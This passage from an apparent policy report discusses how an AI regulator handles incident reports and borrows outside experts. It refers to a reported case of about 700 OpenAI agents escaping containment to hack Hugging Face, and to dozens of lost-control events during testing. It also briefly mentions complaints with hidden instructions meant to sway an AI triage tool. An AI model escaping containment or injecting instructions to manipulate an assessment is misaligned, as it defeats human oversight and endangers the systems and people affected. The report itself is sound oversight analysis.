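The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July 2026. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) summarises the state's complaint, which says that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. On the day of the announcement, a regulator could not be sure that every agent had stopped or that none had entered other systems. The illustrative unit would therefore ask OpenAI about both, call Hugging Face to compare the answers, and alert the cybersecurity agency. Meanwhile, a lawyer could work out whether the unit had any authority over testing before release.

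The unit should also announce that it is looking into the matter. Soares reports that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had responded to the incident with silence. A short statement takes little time and doesn't commit the regulator to a conclusion.

The break-in also shows why staff should group reports by cause as well as by event. OpenAI told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these were cyberattacks, and an officer who read the reports one at a time might have put most of them in the lowest level. Together they suggest a problem with how the company contains its agents. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape before the attack, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

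Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that Bonta says OpenAI has not given enough detail about dozens of the other incidents. No court has yet ruled on the case. OpenAI replies that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge. If so, the illustrative unit has a good reason to ask its other developers how often they have lost control of agents.

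The anonymous employee's case needs more careful handling. The case officer first uses the secure inbox to ask for dates and document names, then compares the answers with the developer's safety report. If the unit asks the developer only about the skipped tests, the developer may work out who reported them. Asking for the records of all its safety tests would protect the employee better, though staff would have more to read.

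A lawyer checks on the first day whether the information in the panel's alert is complete, because the two-week period starts only once it is. A tester then has time to read the evidence before the unit decides whether to request documents or evaluate the model. The unit puts the 340 chatbot complaints into one file, since one officer can confirm the problem in a few minutes by opening the chatbot. Handling each complaint separately, at half a day each, would take 170 staff-days.

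### False alarms and missed cases

Suppose the unit receives 2,000 reports a year, of which 20 are serious. A first reading takes a tenth of a day per report, or 200 staff-days in total. That leaves 400 of the unit's 600 staff-days, enough for only 200 full assessments at two days each.

With a strict sorting rule, staff send 80 per cent of the serious reports and 5 per cent of the others for full assessment. They catch 16 serious cases, miss four and investigate 99 false alarms. These assessments take 230 days, not counting the first reading. With a lenient rule, staff send on 95 per cent of the serious reports and 20 per cent of the others. They catch 19 serious cases and investigate 396 false alarms, which takes 830 days. Catching the three extra cases therefore takes 600 more days, or 200 per case, which the unit does not have.

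A short check between the first reading and the full assessment gives a better result. Suppose staff use the lenient rule, then spend a quarter of a day checking each of the 415 selected reports, perhaps making a phone call. If the check removes three quarters of the false alarms and mistakenly removes one serious case, 117 reports go on to full assessment.

| Method | Serious cases caught | False alarms assessed in full | Staff-days, including first reading |
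|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 16 | 99 | 430 |
| Lenient rule | 19 | 396 | 1,030 |
| Lenient rule and short check | 18 | 99 | 538 |

The NRC also works in stages when it looks for accident precursors, events that could have led to core damage if more had gone wrong. In the 2013 fiscal year, it began with 458 candidates, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*. It removed 334 of them using a checklist of whether the plant's safety features still worked, and another 72 using the colour grades. That left 52 candidates, about one in nine, for detailed analysis, and 17 of those were precursors.

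The unit still has to review what it set aside. In the example, the 1,883 reports that got no full assessment include two serious ones, and a random check of 100 has only a 10 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Random checks are better at revealing a faulty sorting rule, because if the rule had set aside 20 serious reports, the same check would find at least one about two times in three. To find individual missed cases, staff should reopen old reports whenever a new one concerns the same model or safeguard.

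### Complaints written by AI

A regulator may soon receive far more complaints because anyone can now use a chatbot to write one in minutes. Kingsley Napley's *Growing Risks for Regulators in the Age of AI* (2026), by a lawyer who prepares cases for British professional regulators, describes longer complaints full of irrelevant legal material. Its evidence is anecdotal because the regulators had not yet published figures for the period.

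If reports to the illustrative unit doubled to 4,000, and their extra length raised the first reading from 0.1 to 0.15 days each, first readings would take all 600 days. Kingsley Napley suggests a word limit for the first submission, after which staff can ask for more. This is sensible because triage needs only a few facts. Staff should judge complaints by the facts they can check, and not reject any for looking as if AI wrote them. Someone who struggles to write in an official language may have used a chatbot to describe a real danger.

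Regulators can also use AI for the first sorting. A model could group duplicates, summarise long complaints and suggest a level. If that cut the first reading to 0.05 days per report, 4,000 reports would take 200 days, the same as before the increase. Staff would still have more false alarms to assess.

The AI tool should be able to raise a report's level but not close the report. A sender could hide instructions in a complaint to change how the model rates it, and the model may overlook an unfamiliar kind of danger. The law may also limit automation. PPC Land reports that the privacy statement for the AI Office's channel for companies rules out using personal data for automated decisions. The unit should process whistleblowers' reports only on computers it controls, because otherwise it might send an employee's accusation to the developer the employee is accusing.

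Before relying on the tool, the unit can test it on old reports that staff have already sorted, including 20 serious ones. Catching all 20 would be encouraging but not conclusive, because a tool that misses one serious report in eight would still catch all 20 about 7 per cent of the time. Staff should therefore keep reading a random sample of the reports the tool rates as minor, and repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model.

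## Using experts from outside the regulator

Sorting a report correctly is of little use if nobody on the staff can answer the question it raises. The illustrative 36-person unit has two testers for chemical and biological risks, and an alert might depend on a detail of virology that neither has studied. AI regulators have had trouble hiring specialists of any kind, so the unit may not be able to hire a virologist.

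### Why a regulator cannot simply hire

AI companies pay far more than the AI Office, and Dagens PS reports that the EU's rigid pay scales slow its recruitment. Hiring also takes several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that some candidates take other jobs while they wait. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the Office had not filled the post about nine months later. By August 2026 it had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, according to Verdict. In the illustrative unit, where each person has 150 days a year for regulatory work, a 20-month vacancy would lose 250 staff-days, most of the time needed for a thorough model test.

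The AI Office can hire only EU citizens, and it faces informal pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of European AI specialists is very small. Many of them move to the United States for higher pay or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. Short contracts also make hiring harder, because few people will move to another country for a job that may soon end. Jimmy Farrell called for secure contracts, as well as better pay, to address this problem.

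The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) pays more than the usual civil service salary and accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. By August 2025, less than two years after it was founded, it had about 250 staff, around 90 of them technical. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI that year. But AISI also started with more than twice the Office's funding, and its staff do research instead of legal casework, so its hiring terms explain only part of the difference between the two. Higher pay alone would not allow the AI Office to hire Canadians, because they are not eligible to apply.

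### Six ways to borrow expertise

A regulator can borrow experts instead of hiring them, but it then has to consider whom else they work for.

| Source | Cost to the regulator | Speed | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Modest fees and administrative work | Slow to set up, quick to consult | Members' other jobs and research funding |
| Contracted evaluators | High fees | Months to award a contract | Work for developers, or hope of further contracts |
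| Secondments | Salary and training | A few months | Loyalty to a past or future employer |
| Government testing institutes | Often no fee | Depends on their access and research plans | Need for developers' goodwill |
| Mandatory audits | Low, because the developer pays | Usually once a year | The auditor wants to keep its client |
| Shared pools | A share of salaries | Quick, unless several regulators need help at once | Regulators compete for the same experts |

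### The EU's Scientific Panel

The European Commission invited applications for its Scientific Panel in June 2025 and appointed the 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The panel took almost a year to set up, but the AI Office could then consult it quickly. After a special meeting on 9 October, members contributed questions to the requests for information about loss of control that the Office addressed to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the questions covered every case in which a model had escaped containment, any effect on the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

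The panel can include people whom the Office cannot hire. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows up to a fifth of members to come from outside the EU and the European Economic Area. Of the 60 members on the Commission's list, 11 come from outside, including Yoshua Bengio from Canada.

Panel members receive a fee only for tasks that the AI Office requests. An expert who spends two weeks preparing an alert on their own initiative may earn nothing, which could discourage warnings about dangers that the Office has not thought of. The panel also takes up the Office's staff time, because the Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre have to manage conflicts of interest and process requests for help from national authorities.

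Members of the European Commission's scientific panel cannot work for an AI provider during their two-year terms, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) also required applicants to declare five years of relevant jobs, consultancy and research funding. The Commission publishes the declarations of those it appoints. The United Nations' AI panel is less open. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised it for naming its funders without giving amounts, conditions or members' individual interests.

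Staff still have to read the declarations and act on them. For example, Adam Gleave, a panel member, co-founded FAR.AI, a non-profit that evaluates models for the AI Office under contract. A warning from the panel about biological risks could create more work for such contractors. The Commission can take conflicts into account when it assigns tasks, so the problem is manageable if staff notice it.

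### Contracted evaluators

In May 2025 the Commission invited bids for technical help with AI safety, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported that the six contracts were worth €9.08 million. Five cover particular risks, and the sixth covers software for testing AI agents. Nine months later, FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that a group it leads had won the three-year contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

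*Your AI safety org could get EU funding* gives the value of that contract as €1.8 million, or €600,000 a year. At an illustrative rate of €1,000 a day, this pays for 600 expert days a year, enough for two of the 300-day model tests in the example unit's budget. But according to the tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the money also has to cover workshops with the AI Office's staff, the development of private tests and briefings for the Office on new dangers.

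The European Commission can now appoint evaluators faster. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it keep a list of approved experts and choose from it without a new selection procedure, or appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. The Commission must consider an expert's contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, and whether the expert can keep confidential information secure. The developer can object to the choice of expert but must give reasons.

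Few organisations can do this work, so ties between them are common. SecureBio (2026), a member of FAR.AI's group, had won a similar contract from the US government's testing centre. That experience is useful, but if both governments rely on SecureBio's tests, they may miss the same danger. SaferAI, another member, has publicly urged the Commission to use its powers, and a developer's lawyers could cite this as evidence of bias. Technopolis Group, which won work on risks to society, had helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice, so it may be slower than an outsider to find fault with the Code.

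Developers can also put pressure on evaluators. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they were worried about trade secrets. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to test its models cannot easily refuse such demands. Evaluators appointed by the Commission are in a stronger position because the Commission can order the developer to give them access. In some cases, they can get as much access as the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging so that it cannot watch what the evaluators try.

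### Government testing institutes

AISI has no commercial reason to please developers, but it needs their permission to test a model. Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before the model's launch on 1 September 2026, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that AISI would not get access to new models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

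The AI Office could borrow testers from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, but ENISA has also had trouble getting access to models. Anthropic proposed giving it access to Mythos in late May 2026 but did so only in September, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. Just before the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) reported that the Office and its contractors had struggled to get access to some models.

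The Office can now order a developer to give access, which solves part of the problem, but American export restrictions complicated the talks over Mythos. If the US government forbade a company to share a model that the Office had ordered it to share, the company could not obey both.

### Audits that developers pay for

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. This saves the state money, but an auditor that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Boeing employees who approved parts of the 737 MAX for the US aviation regulator faced a stronger version of this conflict. An outside auditor is much more independent than an employee only if it can afford to lose the client.

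The AI Office is developing a system to score outside evaluators, including those that developers hire, on their qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should know the subject, be able to test for systemic risks, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. Experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal in July 2026. Some of them may later want good scores, so the Office should be careful about letting them set the criteria.

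Very strict criteria could leave only two or three qualified auditors. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel describes how the big American credit rating agencies successfully lobbied for high barriers against competitors, creating an oligopoly that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. A regulator could reduce this danger by first admitting new auditors for small parts of an audit. It could also choose the auditor itself and bill the developer, so that the auditor has less reason to please the company it audits.

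Annual audits go out of date quickly. If a developer updates its model every month, an audit in January examines one of the year's 12 versions. The regulator still has to check the safeguards after major updates.

### Pools shared between regulators

The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, founded in July 2020, connects four regulators. They have formed joint teams on subjects such as algorithms and encryption, but each keeps its own staff. France has gone further with PEReN, a national centre that supplies data scientists to the regulators of digital platforms.

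The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, proposed a shared hub of AI experts, which is closer to the French model. It had interviewed regulators of different sizes and found gaps in their readiness for AI, including the lack of a common vocabulary. The regulators also thought that existing forums fell short of what they needed. The institute recommended basing the hub in an independent research organisation because regulators feared that a government unit would threaten their independence. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin called the proposal modest compared with the problems the institute had described. A shared hub is still useful for small regulators that could never employ a full team.

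The earlier queueing example suggests that three busy testers who each work for a different regulator could finish requests in less than half the time if they shared one queue. The regulators would need to agree in advance whose emergency comes first. Each could also get a fixed number of testing days, so that no one regulator uses up the testers' time.

British regulators have since asked for money and coordination. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that three of them spoke to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February 2026. They said that existing law largely covers discrimination by AI, but that they lack the resources to enforce it. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, said its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, equivalent to a 35 per cent cut in real terms. Restoring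 its value would require a budget of about £26 million.

The regulators wanted a coordinating body rather than a single AI regulator. They had a stake in the decision, because a new regulator might take over some of their work and funding. The committee, however, was strongly interested in a dedicated AI regulator. A coordinating body with no experts of its own would do little to relieve the shortage the regulators described.

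### Secondments and the risk of capture

A secondment brings someone into the regulator from another employer for a limited time. Someone from an AI company may know how its safety tests work, but may also bring the company's assumptions. Von Knebel warns that a regulator can come to depend on a company's experts even if nobody is corrupt. The company can choose which evidence to share, or send more than the staff can read. Officials may also begin to see its employees as colleagues. A regulator with few staff is at greater risk because it cannot check much of what companies tell it.

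The case for secondments is that a regulator without expertise also depends on companies, because it has to accept their explanations. Von Knebel cites studies in which companies often preferred to hire officials who had been tougher than average. If AI companies do the same, an official who wants to join one later has a reason to learn the subject well and ask hard questions. But other evidence shows that commissioners who later took jobs in industry became more supportive of its interests in their last year in office.

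Both findings can be true, because an official may build a reputation through years of tough decisions, then become more lenient when a particular job is in sight. Von Knebel does not give the size of either effect, and a commissioner has much more power than a tester on loan. The second finding is still worrying for secondments, because the whole of a one-year secondment falls within the person's last year at the regulator.

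To limit conflicts of interest, the unit could borrow people mainly from universities and other regulators. Someone from a developer could train staff or design tests, but should not work on cases involving that developer or its competitors. A long ban on joining the industry afterwards would reduce conflicts further, but would put off many of the people the regulator needs.

A secondment also provides less work than its full length, because training takes time. Suppose a virologist joins the illustrative unit for six months, or 100 working days. If the virologist spends 20 days learning the unit's procedures and colleagues spend 15 days teaching them, the unit gains 65 days. It gains more if the virologist leaves a test manual that the permanent staff can use.

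### What has to stay inside

The regulator's own staff have to decide what question an outside expert will answer. If they ask "Is this model safe?", an evaluator will probably run the tests it already has. A better question is whether the public version, with web search and ten attempts at each task, helps people without laboratory training complete steps they otherwise could not. Staff should also write down which results would lead the regulator to act, because only they know which evidence would change its decision.

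Staff also need enough skill to judge the answer. Suppose the evaluator reports that 8 of 20 people (40 per cent) completed a dangerous step using the model, compared with 5 of 20 (25 per cent) without it. Even if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in four. An official without training in statistics might order new safeguards on this weak evidence, where a tester would ask for a larger trial.

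The regulator has to make the legal decision because outside experts have no authority to order changes or impose fines. Under the AI Act, they carry out evaluations on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission decides what action to take. A lawyer defending that decision in court needs to understand the evaluation well enough to explain why it was fair.

These tasks need fewer people than a complete test, but those people must be skilled. A regulator that contracts out all its testing will eventually have nobody who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one.

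### How many staff-days an outside evaluation takes

Suppose the 36-person unit pays outside experts to do one of its thorough model tests. All the figures are illustrative.

| Work for the unit's own staff | Staff-days |
|---|---|
| Write the question and decide which results would lead to action | 15 |
| Choose the evaluator and check its interests and security | 10 |
| Draft the access order and settle technical details with the developer | 15 |
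| Answer the evaluator's questions during the test | 10 |
| Repeat 20 of the evaluator's 100 test tasks | 30 |
| Judge the results and prepare the legal decision | 20 |
| **Total** | **100** |

If the unit's own 300-day test includes work on the question and the decision, hiring an evaluator saves 200 days. The remaining 100 days are still 5 per cent of the unit's discretionary time. Setting up the contract might take another 60 days, so a single outside evaluation would take 160 days of staff time. If the unit uses the same contract for six evaluations, the average falls to 110 days.

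With outside experts, the unit could do six such evaluations in 660 staff-days, including time spent on the contract, instead of 1,800. If each evaluation takes the experts 300 days at €1,000 a day, they would cost €1.8 million for all six, as much as the AI Office's three-year contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Repeating some of the evaluator's tasks is the check that takes the most staff time, so managers may be tempted to skip it. If the evaluator scored 10 of its 100 tasks wrongly, repeating 20 at random would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the errors. Without this check, the unit might not learn of the errors until the developer's lawyers pointed them out.

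Some outside evaluations will fail to answer the question. If one in five is unusable and the unit has to redo the test itself, the average staff time per evaluation rises from 100 days to 160. Using an outside evaluator would still save staff time unless more than two thirds of the evaluations were unusable.

Using an outside evaluator saves less time on small jobs, because much of the work in the table takes about as long for a short test as for a long one. If the unit's testers could do a test themselves in 40 days, writing the question, choosing an evaluator and arranging access would also take 40 days before the evaluator began.
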